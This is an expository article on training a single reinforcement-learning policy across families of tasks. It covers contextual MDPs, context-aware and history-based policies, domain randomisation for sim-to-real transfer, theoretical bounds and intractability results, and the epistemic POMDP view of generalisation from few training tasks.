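# Training one policy for many tasks by giving it the goal or the dynamics as input

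## Families of tasks, context, and testing on unseen tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy chooses actions, a numerical reward scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Researchers have usually trained and tested a policy on the same task. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this habit with supervised learning, where the standard practice is to test a model on data it wasn't trained on.

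Working machines rarely have just one task. For example, a robot arm that pushes boxes across a table has to handle boxes of different weights, tables with different friction, and a new destination each time. Training a separate policy for every combination is impractical, so researchers train one policy on many variations and hope that it also works on variations it wasn't trained on. How well it works depends partly on its inputs, which may be only the positions of the arm and the box, or may also include the destination, the box's weight and the table's friction.

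### A single task

Box-pushing is a real laboratory problem. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a Fetch Robotics arm to push a puck to a random spot on a table, and Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, set a Franka Emika Panda arm to push a box. With one object, one table and one target, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. In the puck experiment they are:

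- the states, S: 52 numbers for the arm's joint angles and speeds, the position of the gripper, and the puck's position, orientation and velocity;
- the actions, A: seven target angles, one per joint;
- the dynamics, T(s′ | s, a): the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s;
- the reward, R: 0 when the puck is within 7 centimetres of the target, −1 otherwise;
- the starting distribution, p(s₀): the arm in a default pose and the puck at a random place within a fixed area.

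"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. One run of the task is an episode, which in the simulated puck experiment lasts 100 steps, or about four seconds. The return is the sum of the episode's rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, an episode in which the puck spends 30 steps away from the target has a return of −30, and one in which it never arrives has a return of −100. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. Many algorithms use a value function to do this. V(s) is the average return a policy will collect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same average when the first action is a.

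All of these numbers apply only to one target and one puck. If the target moves to the other end of the table, a state that was nearly a success becomes a poor one, even though the 52 numbers are unchanged. One way to handle this is to use universal value function approximators, which estimate value from the state and the goal together.

### From one task to a family

A heavier box changes the dynamics, because the same push from the same position moves it a shorter distance, and a new target changes the reward. The states and actions stay the same in both cases.

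Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, gave such a family its usual formal description. A contextual MDP consists of a set of contexts C, one shared set of states, one shared set of actions, and a rule that turns each context c into an ordinary MDP:

M(c) = (S, A, T(s′ | s, a, c), R(s, a, c), p(s₀ | c))

The environment sets a context at the start of each episode, at random or in some other way, and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. For the arm, the context c consists of the target position, box mass, and friction. Hallak and colleagues mostly studied a small, finite set of contexts. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) applies much the same definition to contexts that vary continuously, as mass and friction do.

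One could instead treat the mass of the box as one more entry in the state. Hallak and colleagues objected that this produces a large MDP made of disconnected pieces, since no action leads from a state with a light box to a state with a heavy one. Kirk and colleagues put the context into the state anyway and require that the probability of moving between contexts be zero. The two versions describe the same tasks. Kirk and colleagues also add a probability distribution over contexts and an observation function, which specifies how much of the state and context the policy receives. These additions separate the facts that vary from the facts that the policy receives.

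Older lines of work are special cases of the contextual MDP. In goal-reaching, c affects only the reward. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an empty grid in which the goal is sometimes to the right of the agent and sometimes to the left. The rewards for moving left and right swap, but the effect of each move stays the same. In the hidden-parameter MDP, the reward is fixed and c affects only the dynamics. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) proposed it two years before the contextual MDP, with the examples of a batter who picks up bats of different lengths and a driver who changes cars. The box-pushing family is more general than either, because its target changes the reward and its mass and friction change the dynamics. A context can also change where episodes start or what the sensors show.

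Published test problems do not cover these cases evenly. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics, but none varies the reward alone and only one varies the dynamics alone. Benjamins and colleagues built CARL, a library of familiar control problems with adjustable settings. Of its 145 adjustable features, 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward, so results from CARL are mostly evidence about how well policies handle changes in dynamics and provide little evidence about changes in goals.

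Not every change in the dynamics calls for a change in behaviour. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the mass and length of the pole in cartpole, a standard task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, and noted that the best policy stayed the same. If the pole falls to the left, the cart should go left, however long the pole is. In other families of tasks, the best action in a given state depends on the context, and Benjamins and colleagues prove that a policy may then need the context to be optimal across the whole family.

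### What reaches the policy

For any one fact in the context there are three possibilities. The policy may receive it as an input, it may be able to work it out from experience, or it may have no way of getting it. The matching policies are:

- π(s, c), a context-aware policy, which receives the fact along with the state;
- π(history), which receives the states and actions so far in the episode, and sometimes the rewards;
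- π(s), a context-agnostic policy, which receives the current state and nothing else. Some papers call it "context-oblivious" or "hidden".

The classification applies to each fact separately, so one policy can receive some facts as input and infer others. Peng and colleagues gave their policy the target directly but left out mass and friction. Instead, the network had a memory of past states and actions from which it could infer the dynamics. In an alternative that they credit to Yu and colleagues, a context estimator predicts mass and friction from recent experience, and the policy takes the predictions as inputs. This approach requires someone to decide in advance which physical quantities to predict, which Peng and colleagues considered hard for complicated systems.

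An agent that has to infer its context loses reward while it is doing so. The motivating example for Hallak and colleagues was a website whose visitors differ in age, gender and location. The site has to guess each visitor's type from the pages they open, and it serves the wrong content until it guesses correctly. Its total loss compared with an agent that knows each visitor's type from the start therefore grows in proportion to the number of visits, however good its models become. If visits are too short to identify a visitor's type, Hallak and colleagues suggest using the policy with the best worst-case performance.

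The arm has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Before the gripper touches the box, nothing in the history depends on the box's mass, so even a policy with a perfect memory must make first contact without knowing the mass. After contact, the box's motion gives information about its mass and friction, but not about the target. The target affects only the reward, so a memory that stores states and actions without rewards, like the one in the puck experiment, could never recover it. Kirk and colleagues remark that where rewards vary, a single policy often needs some indication of the goal to solve the whole set.

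A policy of the form π(s) needs no separate context input when the state already contains the relevant facts. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a maze called Four Rooms in which the doorways and the goal change from episode to episode. The policy receives a picture of the whole maze, including the doorways and the goal. A box's weight, by contrast, cannot be determined from a single reading of its position and speed.

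A simulator's program contains every parameter, so experimenters can also give a policy the true context and use it as a reference for the others, called an oracle. They can instead use the true context only during training, as privileged information. Peng and colleagues gave the true mass and friction to the value function but not to the policy, which is the only one of the two that the finished robot needs.

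### Separate contexts for training and testing

Experimenters test whether a policy handles new tasks by training it on one set of contexts and then running it on another, with no further training. They measure this zero-shot generalisation by the average return over the test contexts. The policy may not learn across test episodes, but a policy with memory, π(history), may adjust within an episode. Iannotta and colleagues use three sets, for training, validation and testing, and sample each so that it covers the range of contexts.

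Many papers also report the generalisation gap, the average return on the training contexts minus that on the test contexts. The gap is a weak measure on its own because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues recommend putting test performance first.

A second problem is that contexts differ in difficulty. If the arm does worse with heavy boxes, the policy may have failed to generalise, or heavy boxes may be harder for any policy. Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *Dreaming of Many Worlds* by training expert policies on selected contexts. They then rescale every score so that 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the expert for the nearest selected context.

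How the test contexts relate to the training contexts matters at least as much as the scoring. Suppose the arm trains on boxes between 1 and 3 kilograms. A test at 2.2 kilograms is interpolation because it falls inside the training range, and a test at 5 kilograms is extrapolation because it falls outside. When the context includes two facts, there is also an intermediate case. In an example from the survey, a policy trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that each occurred in training but never together, which the survey calls combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation whatever the gravity. These distinctions require facts whose values have a meaningful order, so they don't apply to benchmarks that generate game levels from random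 seeds, where no seed lies between two others in any useful sense.

Prasanna and colleagues trained context-agnostic policies on cartpole from camera images, using 100 sampled values of one physical setting at a time. When pole length varied, the policies scored 1.000 inside the training range and 0.169 outside it. When gravity varied, they scored 1.000 and 0.995. The task and learning method were the same in both cases, so how well a method generalises to new dynamics depends on which setting varies and how far the test values are from the training range. Kirk and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect standard methods to behave correctly at entirely unseen values, and that success there requires prior knowledge or adaptation during the episode. But the gravity result shows that policies can do well outside the training range in some cases.

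### Randomised simulators and real robots

Much of the interest in unseen contexts comes from robotics. Training on a physical arm is slow and can damage it, so engineers train the policy in simulation and then run it on the real arm, which is called sim-to-real transfer. Because the simulator never matches reality exactly, the real context in which the policy is tested may fall outside the range of simulated contexts used in training.

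The common remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new settings for each episode from a wide range, in the hope that the real system falls inside or near it. Peng and colleagues randomised 95 parameters, including the puck's mass (0.1 to 0.4 kilograms) and its friction coefficient (0.1 to 5). On the real arm, a policy trained without randomisation failed in all 10 trials. A randomised policy without memory succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and one with a learned memory succeeded in 89% of 28. The benefit of randomising is hard to doubt, but the evidence for memory comes from few trials. A network given the last eight states and actions instead succeeded in only 70% of 20 trials. The choice of what to randomise also mattered. The success rate of the policy with memory fell to 48% on the real arm when puck friction was fixed during training, and to 29% when the time between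 actions was fixed.

Domain randomisation and context-agnostic training are separate choices, although papers often use the first term for the second, and Prasanna and colleagues treat the two as similar. Randomisation determines which contexts occur in training, and the policy may still receive the context, infer it or do without it. For example, the puck policy with memory was trained on randomised contexts and could use its memory to infer them.

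Kirk and colleagues doubt that giving a policy an explicit context input is useful for sim-to-real transfer, because a real robot cannot directly observe its own friction coefficient. This argument holds if the policy needs the true value, but it is weaker if an estimate from a few seconds of motion is good enough. Iannotta and colleagues test whether such an estimate is sufficient.

### Contexts that change during an episode

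In the position paper *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) accepts most of this framework but objects to treating context as a single static input. Biedenkapp argues that randomisation alone produces policies that do well on average but less well in each particular environment, and that using explicit context is more principled. The paper divides context into allogenic context, which the environment imposes (gravity, the length of a robot's limbs), and autogenic context, which arises from the agent's own behaviour (battery charge, wear on the motors). Allogenic context mostly stays constant but occasionally changes abruptly, as friction does when a robot steps off a pavement onto grass, while autogenic context changes gradually. Biedenkapp calls for methods that handle both kinds and the different speeds at which they change, and that extend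 to abstract context such as an agent's role in a team or the traffic law of the country it is driving through.

These are proposals without experiments, and part of the disagreement is about terminology. Under the definition of Hallak and colleagues, the level of a battery that drains during an episode is part of the state, not the context, and a policy that receives it there already has the information it needs. The change from pavement to grass is harder to fit into this definition, because friction that jumps halfway through an episode breaks the rule that a context stays fixed. A policy that settled on a friction estimate in the first few seconds would use the wrong estimate on the grass.

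## Proofs about when a policy must know the context

Benjamins and colleagues use a small family of tasks to illustrate how missing context hurts an agent. In the first task, action a₀ takes the agent from a starting state to a state with reward 10. The second task changes the dynamics, so a₀ leads to a different state with reward 1. The third keeps the original dynamics but changes the reward, so a₀ leads to the same state as in the first task but earns only 1. An agent that sees only the starting state cannot tell which task it is in.

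To put a figure on the loss, take two equally likely contexts and add a second action, a₁, that is good exactly when a₀ is bad:

| Action | Reward in context 1 | Reward in context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 10 | 1 |
| a₁ | 1 | 10 |

A context-aware policy picks the better action each time and earns 10. A context-agnostic policy has to behave the same way in both contexts. If it picks a₀ with probability p, its average reward is

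½[10p + (1 − p)] + ½[p + 10(1 − p)] = 5.5

for every value of p, so choosing at random doesn't help.

Suppose the agent now makes this choice k times in one episode, with the context fixed, and sees each reward. A policy with memory still averages 5.5 on the first choice, but it can infer the context from the first reward and earn 10 on every later choice, for an average total of 10k − 4.5. That is 4.5 less than the context-aware policy earns, however long the episode lasts, or 4.5/k less per choice, which is 0.045 when k is 100. The context-agnostic policy loses an average of 4.5 on every choice, or 450 over 100 choices.

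If only the rewards swap, the memory must include rewards, as with the puck's target. If the two actions swap destinations instead, a memory of states and actions is enough.

### Conflict states

Benjamins and colleagues call a policy optimal for a contextual MDP only if no other policy has a higher expected return in any M(c). Their Proposition 1 states that with two contexts, c₁ and c₂, either a single context-agnostic policy is optimal in both, or there is at least one conflict state, where the two contexts require different actions.

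The proof starts with a policy that is optimal in c₁ and checks each state in turn:

1. If the agent can reach the state in both contexts, and the policy's action is not optimal in c₂, this is a conflict state.
2. If the agent can reach the state in both contexts and the action is optimal in both, keep it.
3. If the agent can reach the state in only one context, use the action that is optimal there. This does no harm in the other context, where the state never comes up.

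If the first case never occurs, the other two produce a policy that is optimal in both contexts. There is a real conflict only when no action is optimal in both. If two actions are optimal in c₁ but only one of them is optimal in c₂, the c₁ policy may use the one that is not optimal in c₂, which looks like a conflict even though the contexts share an optimal action.

Theorem 1 extends this to whole families by showing that an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist for any contextual MDP only if the policy receives the context as well as the state. Suppose that no policy π(s) is optimal in both c₁ and c₂. By Proposition 1, there is then a state s′ where the two contexts need different actions. A policy π(s) does the same thing at s′ in both, so it is suboptimal in at least one. A policy π(s, c) can be optimal in both, because each context on its own is an ordinary MDP with an optimal policy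 π*_c, and we can set π(s, c) = π*_c(s). Benjamins and colleagues add that the argument holds for policies that choose actions at random.

This last step treats the context-aware policy as a collection of separate policies, one for each value of the context c. It proves that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it. It also doesn't prove that a network that has learned suitable policies for some contexts will have them for others, which zero-shot generalisation requires.

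To measure how far a policy falls short, Benjamins and colleagues define the optimality gap as

OG = E_c[G(c, π*_c) − G(c, π)]

where G(c, π) is the return of policy π in context c, and E_c is the average over the test contexts. In the two-context example the gap is 4.5 for one choice. Unlike the generalisation gap, it compares the policy with the best possible one. That best return is often unknown, and Benjamins and colleagues suggest training a specialist on each context as a stand-in, as they do in their own simulations. If the specialists are themselves imperfect, the estimated gap comes out too small.

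The theorem does not specify the size of the gap. Benjamins and colleagues note that one can construct families in which a context-agnostic policy does arbitrarily badly. They also expect, based on intuition and without a proof, that the gap will grow as the contexts become more varied and as small changes in context have larger effects.

### When the state is enough

A guarantee meant to cover every family can fail for the worst one and still hold for many others. If the observation already reveals the context, as the picture of the whole maze does in Four Rooms, no two contexts share an observation, so they cannot require different actions for the same one. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that this is how reinforcement learning usually copes with varied tasks, but they do not consider it reliable. There is also no conflict if the best action for each observation is the same in every context,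 as in cartpole with poles of different lengths.

The proof sketch counts every state the agent could reach, but a policy's return depends only on the states it visits. Suppose a robot's best route across a building is the same in every context, and the contexts differ only in which way to turn in a side corridor. The corridor contains a conflict state, but a robot that stays on the route never reaches it. A single policy can therefore be optimal from the starting state without being optimal from every state. The intractability result below depends on the difference between these two kinds of optimality.

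A policy with memory loses less from not knowing the context, but it still does not meet the theorem's standard of being optimal in every context. In the repeated choice, its first action is a guess, so it is suboptimal in at least one context. Over 100 choices, the loss is small enough for most purposes.

### Best on average

Most training algorithms maximise the average return over the training contexts, rather than looking for a policy that is optimal in every context. In a finite problem, some policy always achieves the maximum average, even when conflict states rule out one that is optimal everywhere. Such a policy can be far from optimal in a rare context, because that context contributes little to the average.

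Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) construct such a case in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. A safe action earns ½ point in every context. A risky action earns 1 point in one context and less than ¼ in all the others. An episode lasts H steps, and there are 4H + 5 equally likely contexts, so H = 100 gives 405 contexts. Compared with the safe action, trying the risky action once loses more than ¼ point in 404 contexts, or about 0.25 averaged over all 405. It can gain at most 50 points in the remaining context, or about 0.12 on the same average. The policy that is best on average therefore never tries the risky action. In the context where the risky action earns 1 point, this policy earns 50 points, while a context-aware policy would earn 100. Memory doesn't help because the policy never gathers the evidence that would identify that context.

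Averaging over simulators can also hide a breach of a safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025), a work on safe transfer from simulation, gives an example with two actions and a fixed budget for some cost, such as wear or collisions. Every simulator can be arbitrarily close to the real system, yet the policy with the highest average reward always takes the action that exceeds the budget in reality. Only the other action is safe, and ordinary domain randomisation does not select it under any training distribution. A small error in the simulated cost is enough to cause this, because exceeding the budget by any amount breaks the limit.

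### What memory can replace

Memory can help even when the policy never works out which context it is in. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example from control theory. A system has a single number x as its state and a single number u as its control, with

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1.

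Without control, the magnitude of x grows by 10% at every step. A memoryless linear controller u = kx changes the multiplier from a to a + k, so x decays to zero only if |a + k| < 1. This requires k between −2.1 and −0.1 for a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 for a = −1.1. These ranges do not overlap, so no single k stabilises both systems. But the controller u_t = −0.21·x_{t−1}, which uses only the previous state, stabilises both, and the magnitude of x eventually shrinks by about 15% per step.

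This controller contains no estimate of a and applies one fixed rule in both contexts. A context-aware controller would still do better, because it could set u = −a·x and bring x to zero in one step, apart from random disturbances.

Fujinami and colleagues also prove that policy gradient, a standard training method, finds the best controller with a given length of memory. The proof assumes that the randomised systems are close to one another and that training starts from a controller that already stabilises all of them at no more than eight times the lowest achievable cost. They find such a controller by gradually lengthening the memory during training. They acknowledge that the closeness condition may be stricter than necessary, because it excludes some sets of dissimilar systems that one controller can stabilise.

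Memory does not help when the agent must make the important decision before it has any evidence about the context. In another construction by Chen and colleagues, the agent starts in front of M doors. Behind each door is a passage that takes one step to cross and gives no reward. One passage leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every remaining step, and the others lead to states that give no reward. The context determines which door is the good one. The agent finds out which kind of door it chose only at the end of the passage, and it cannot go back. With 10 doors and 100 steps, a context-aware policy collects a total reward of 98, while the best policy without the context collects 9.8 on average. A robot arm that must commit to a throw before it has felt the object's weight faces a similar problem.

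### Bounds for domain randomisation

Chen and colleagues use this contrast to work out when domain randomisation succeeds. They model the simulator as a set of M MDPs, one of which matches the real system exactly. An MDP is drawn uniformly from this set at the start of each training episode, and training produces the history-dependent policy with the best average return. They measure the sim-to-real gap, which is the optimal return on the real system minus this policy's return there. This is the optimality gap for the real context alone. Because the policy may use its whole history, the results concern randomisation combined with memory.

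To rule out irreversible doors, they assume that from any state the agent can reach any other in at most D steps on average, if it tries to. Without this assumption the gap can be proportional to the episode length H, which is as bad as a gap can get. With it, they prove two upper bounds. The first applies when any two simulators are clearly distinguishable, meaning that for at least one state and action their next-state probabilities differ by a total of δ or more. The gap is then at most of order

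D·M³·log(MH)·log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴

where S is the number of states. The episode length appears only inside logarithms, so the total loss hardly grows as the episode gets longer. The repeated two-action choice is an extreme case, with a loss that doesn't grow at all. The second bound needs no such separation. It is of order

D·√(M³·H·log(MH))

so the loss per step shrinks roughly as 1/√H. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the total loss by a little over 10, where a policy that lost a fixed amount on each step would lose 100 times as much.

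Chen and colleagues construct a simpler policy that loses at most some amount C in every context, and use it to bound the trained policy's loss without describing what the trained policy does. When the simulators are distinguishable, the simpler policy visits the states and actions where they differ, eliminates the simulators that do not fit what it observes, and then follows the optimal policy for the one that remains. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most C. In the worst case, all of that loss falls in a single context, which has a weight of only 1/M in the average, so the loss there can be as large as M × C. Training for the average therefore contributes one factor of M to both bounds.

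Chen and colleagues conclude that both randomisation and memory are essential. Without randomisation the policy may never have trained on dynamics like the real ones, and without memory it cannot adapt to them. They also prove that memory does not fully replace the context. For any history-dependent policy, there is a set of M simulators on which its gap is at least of order √(DMH). The simplest example is a row of M slot machines, one of which pays slightly more than the others. Finding that machine takes many pulls, whereas a policy that received the context would play it from the start.

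These bounds describe how losses grow but give little idea of how large the losses would be on a real robot. If M = 10, D = 10 and the unstated constant in the second bound is 1, that bound drops below H, the largest possible loss, only for episodes of more than about 1.7 million steps. The simulated puck episodes of Peng and colleagues lasted 100 steps. The theory also assumes that training finds the exact best policy and that the real system is in the simulated set.

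Mass and friction vary continuously, so the number of simulators is usually infinite. For this case, Chen and colleagues assume that the trained policy's return changes smoothly among simulators close to the real system. Their bound again grows roughly with √H, but it is also inversely proportional to the probability that the randomisation draws a simulator close to the real system. If 1 draw in 100 is close, the main term is 100 times larger than if every draw is close. Wider randomisation ranges are more likely to include the real system, but they leave fewer draws near it.

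Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, slightly tighten the bound for distinguishable simulators but object to how fast both bounds grow with M. They blame this partly on uniform randomisation, which ignores any data already collected from the real system. They instead fit the distribution of simulator settings to recorded transitions, then train the policy on that distribution. They prove that as the data grow, the fitted distribution narrows to the true settings if no other distribution explains the data equally well. This condition fails if the arm never touches the box in the recordings, for example, because any mass would then fit the data. When the condition holds, the method in effect identifies the context before deployment, so the policy has much less left to infer.

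### Similar tasks that are hard to learn together

All of these results assume that someone can find the best policy. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) studied how much experience finding it requires. They scaled rewards so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, and counted each observation of a state, an action and its outcome as one query.

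Very similar tasks are easy. If the rewards of two tasks differ by at most ξ_r at any step, and their transition probabilities by at most ξ_tr, a classical result called the Simulation Lemma limits the difference in any policy's return to

H·ξ_r + H·ξ_tr

With H = 100 and identical dynamics, reward differences of up to 0.001 per step can change a return by at most 0.1, so a policy trained on one task does nearly as well on the others. At 0.01 per step, the limit is 1, which is the full range of returns, so the lemma no longer guarantees this.

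Malik and colleagues prove that at this second level of similarity, with differences of order 1/H, learning can become intractable. Their result holds under conditions that look generous. The tasks share their states, actions and dynamics, one policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them, a known algorithm solves any single task quickly, and the learner may query any state directly without having to travel there. Even so, for some families any algorithm needs a number of queries of order

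min(|A|^H, 2^d)

to come within ¼ of the best average return that a simple linear policy can achieve. Here |A| is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action.

The construction is a binary tree in which every step is a left or right turn. Halfway down, the tree has divided into 2^(H/2−1) subtrees, or 524,288 when H = 40. One path, the same in every task, earns a total of 1. In each task, each of the other subtrees also contains one path worth 1, but its position varies between tasks. A learner that studies a single task finds a path worth 1 in whichever subtree it tries, so it has no reason to prefer the subtree with the shared path. Averaged across the family of tasks, any path except the shared one earns at most 2/H, which is 0.05 for H = 40. Finding the shared path requires searching a number of subtrees that is exponential in H.

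A context-agnostic policy can be optimal here because the shared path works in every task. The conflict states are off that path, in the other subtrees, where the tasks require different turns. They mislead a learner that has not yet found the path.

The theorem covers policies that do not receive the context, and in this family the context would remove the difficulty. If the tasks were numbered by the position of their extra paths and the policy received the number, it could enter almost any subtree, read the remaining left and right turns from the binary digits, and earn 1 without finding the shared path. An arbitrary label, such as a random seed, would not help in this way. Malik and colleagues show that a few trial runs on the new task do not solve the problem, because an algorithm still needs exponentially many queries during training to solve a new task substantially faster than by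 starting from scratch. They prove similar results for tasks that share a reward and differ slightly in their dynamics.

Their positive result requires one policy to be nearly optimal from every state in every task, not just from the starting state. The algorithm builds a sequence of actions one step at a time. At each step it samples many tasks, tries every action in each, estimates the best return available afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. This fails in the tree, where the best return from every subtree is 1 but different tasks need different paths to get it. Choosing by the average is reliable when one policy achieves all the best returns being averaged. The proof covers only tasks with the same deterministic dynamics, an assumption that Malik and colleagues describe as very restrictive in practice.

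### Learning from a single context

A policy trained in just one context has a further problem. Its context input never changes, so the training data contain nothing about how to use it. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, supply the missing variation by calculation. They assume that:

- the policy observes the context, which stays fixed for the episode;
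- contexts vary continuously, and rewards are not random;
- rewards and dynamics change smoothly with the context, so that their derivatives exist and do not change abruptly;
- at each step the learner also receives those derivatives, which measure how the reward and next state would shift if the context changed slightly.

For an ordinary task, the Bellman equation defines the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Chapman and colleagues' context-enhanced Bellman equation has the same form, but it replaces the unknown dynamics and rewards of a new context c with straight-line extrapolations from the training context c₀. When the next state is a deterministic function f of the state, action and context, the extrapolation is

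f(s, a, c) ≈ f(s, a, c₀) + ∂f/∂c · (c − c₀)

Suppose a push moves a box of m kilograms by 0.6/m metres, and training uses only a 2-kilogram box, which moves 0.3 metres. The derivative there is −0.15 metres per kilogram. For a 2.2-kilogram box, the extrapolation gives 0.27 metres, and the true distance is 0.273. For a 2.4-kilogram box, it gives 0.24 metres, and the true distance is 0.25. Doubling the difference from the training mass raises the error almost fourfold. For a 5-kilogram box, the extrapolation gives −0.15 metres, which would mean the box moves backwards.

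Their main theorems show that errors in the value function grow in the same way. For a fixed policy,

max |Q_CE − Q| ≤ K·‖c − c₀‖²

where Q_CE is the value function from the extrapolated equation, Q is the true one, and K depends on the discount and on how sharply the rewards and dynamics curve. A further theorem turns this into a statement about policies. If the two value functions differ by less than δ for all sufficiently smooth policies, then a policy within ε of optimal under the extrapolation is within 2δ + 2ε of optimal on the real tasks, provided that a comparably smooth policy can do nearly as well as any other there.

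The theorem for deterministic dynamics also requires a small discount factor γ. If the next state changes as fast as the current state and action do, and the policy's action changes as fast as the state, γ must be below ½. A reward ten steps away then counts for less than a thousandth of its value. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. For random dynamics, which a separate theorem covers, Chapman and colleagues computed both value functions exactly on a small grid where the agent sometimes slips. With γ = 0.9, the error still grew with almost exactly the square of the distance.

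For larger problems, they use the idea to generate training data. The algorithm takes a recorded step from the training context, picks a nearby context, shifts the recorded reward and next state by the calculated amounts, and trains the policy on the result with the new context as an input. In a pendulum task with varying gravity and target torque, this consistently beat ordinary training on the single context. For torques above 0.6, it also did much better than domain randomisation over nearby contexts, even though domain randomisation had access to the true simulator. The results on simulated running robots were less consistent. A cheetah-like robot generally did better with the generated data, but for target speeds above 2.6, ordinary training on the single context did best.

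Unlike the result by Malik and colleagues, this one assumes smoothness. In the tree that Malik and colleagues use, moving from one task to the next switches the reward of a path on or off, so there is no derivative to extrapolate from. The effects of mass and friction are often smooth, though contact can break the assumption, since a slightly heavier box may not move at all. Chapman and colleagues also need a simulator that can supply derivatives and a deployed policy that observes the true context. They leave noisy derivatives and hidden contexts to future work.

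## Theory and tests of training on only a few tasks

A policy that receives all the relevant information about its context can still fail in a new context if it has trained on too few to learn what that information means. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. The robot has a hand-drawn map that shows the otters' enclosure. It can follow the map, or it can look through the windows of every enclosure, a method that finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo.

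In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours map-reading. In a new zoo, map-reading is better than peeking only if the robot misreads fewer than 5% of new maps. If it misreads 20%, it finds the otters 80% of the time, while peeking would find them 95% of the time. The best policy for new zoos is then suboptimal in every training zoo.

This does not contradict Theorem 1 of Benjamins and colleagues, which guarantees that some context-aware policy is optimal in every task. A few training tasks do not contain enough information to find that policy.

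### Repeating a wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues produced the same problem in an experiment by turning image classification into a reinforcement learning task. Each episode uses one picture from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten categories, and the agent guesses the category. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent guesses again, up to a total of 20 guesses. They trained on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns Q(s, a) with a neural network, and tested on new pictures. They also gave the algorithm a record of every possible guess for every training picture, so that poor exploration could not explain the result.

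On a new picture, the trained policy either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended. The picture stays the same after a wrong guess, and a deterministic policy π(s) always gives the same answer to the same input. Ghosh and colleagues compared this policy with two alternatives. One guesses at random after a first mistake, and the other tries the categories in order from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but both alternatives did better on the test pictures.

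Suppose the first guess is correct for 90% of new pictures. Repeating that guess after a mistake then loses an average of 2 points per picture, and guessing randomly after the first mistake loses about 0.9. Elimination loses 0.5 if its later guesses are no better than chance, and less if they are better.

An agent without memory cannot eliminate anything, so its best option is to guess at random with suitable probabilities. If it guesses the true category y with probability π(y), it makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average when there is no time limit. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best choice is

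π(y) ∝ √p(y)

where p(y) is the probability, given the training data, that y is correct. With two possible categories at 90% and 10%, the agent should guess the first 75% of the time and the second 25%, which gives an average of 0.6 wrong guesses. Elimination gives 0.1.

### The epistemic POMDP

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the policy sees only part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues argue that limited training data turn even a fully visible task into a POMDP. They call it the epistemic POMDP, because epistemic uncertainty is the kind that comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. They construct it as follows:

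1. Start with a prior P(M), a probability distribution over the MDPs that might be the true one. Each M is a complete family with all its contexts. For the zookeeper, each M is one possible way of matching maps to otter enclosures.
2. Use the training data D to turn the prior into a posterior, P(M | D). Any M that contradicts the training zoos drops out. Those that remain agree about the training zoos but may disagree about new ones.
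3. At the start of each episode, draw one M from the posterior and keep it until the episode ends.
4. Give the policy the ordinary state s, including any visible context, but not the identity of M. The full state is the pair (M, s).

So the zookeeper sees its context, the map, but is not certain how to read it. In Chen and colleagues' model, the policy could learn everything about each simulator in training but could not see which one it was in. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the epistemic POMDP and meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to adapt across a given distribution of tasks. In meta-reinforcement learning the tasks really do vary, whereas the epistemic POMDP assumes one true MDP and represents the learner's uncertainty about it.

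Proposition 5.1 of Ghosh and colleagues states that

J_po(π) = E_{M∼P(M)}[J_M(π) | D]

where J_M(π) is the average return of policy π in M, and J_po(π) is its average return in the epistemic POMDP. The right-hand side is the return that one should expect at test time, given the training data. The proof is short because both sides are the same average over the posterior. It follows that the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected test return.

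The proposition requires a well-specified prior, meaning that the true MDP must be a random draw from P(M). The equality can fail if, for example, the prior wrongly assumes that north is always at the top of a map. Even with a correct prior, the result is only about an average over possible MDPs. Nobody can write down an exact prior for a complicated task such as a video game, so practical methods have to approximate the posterior.

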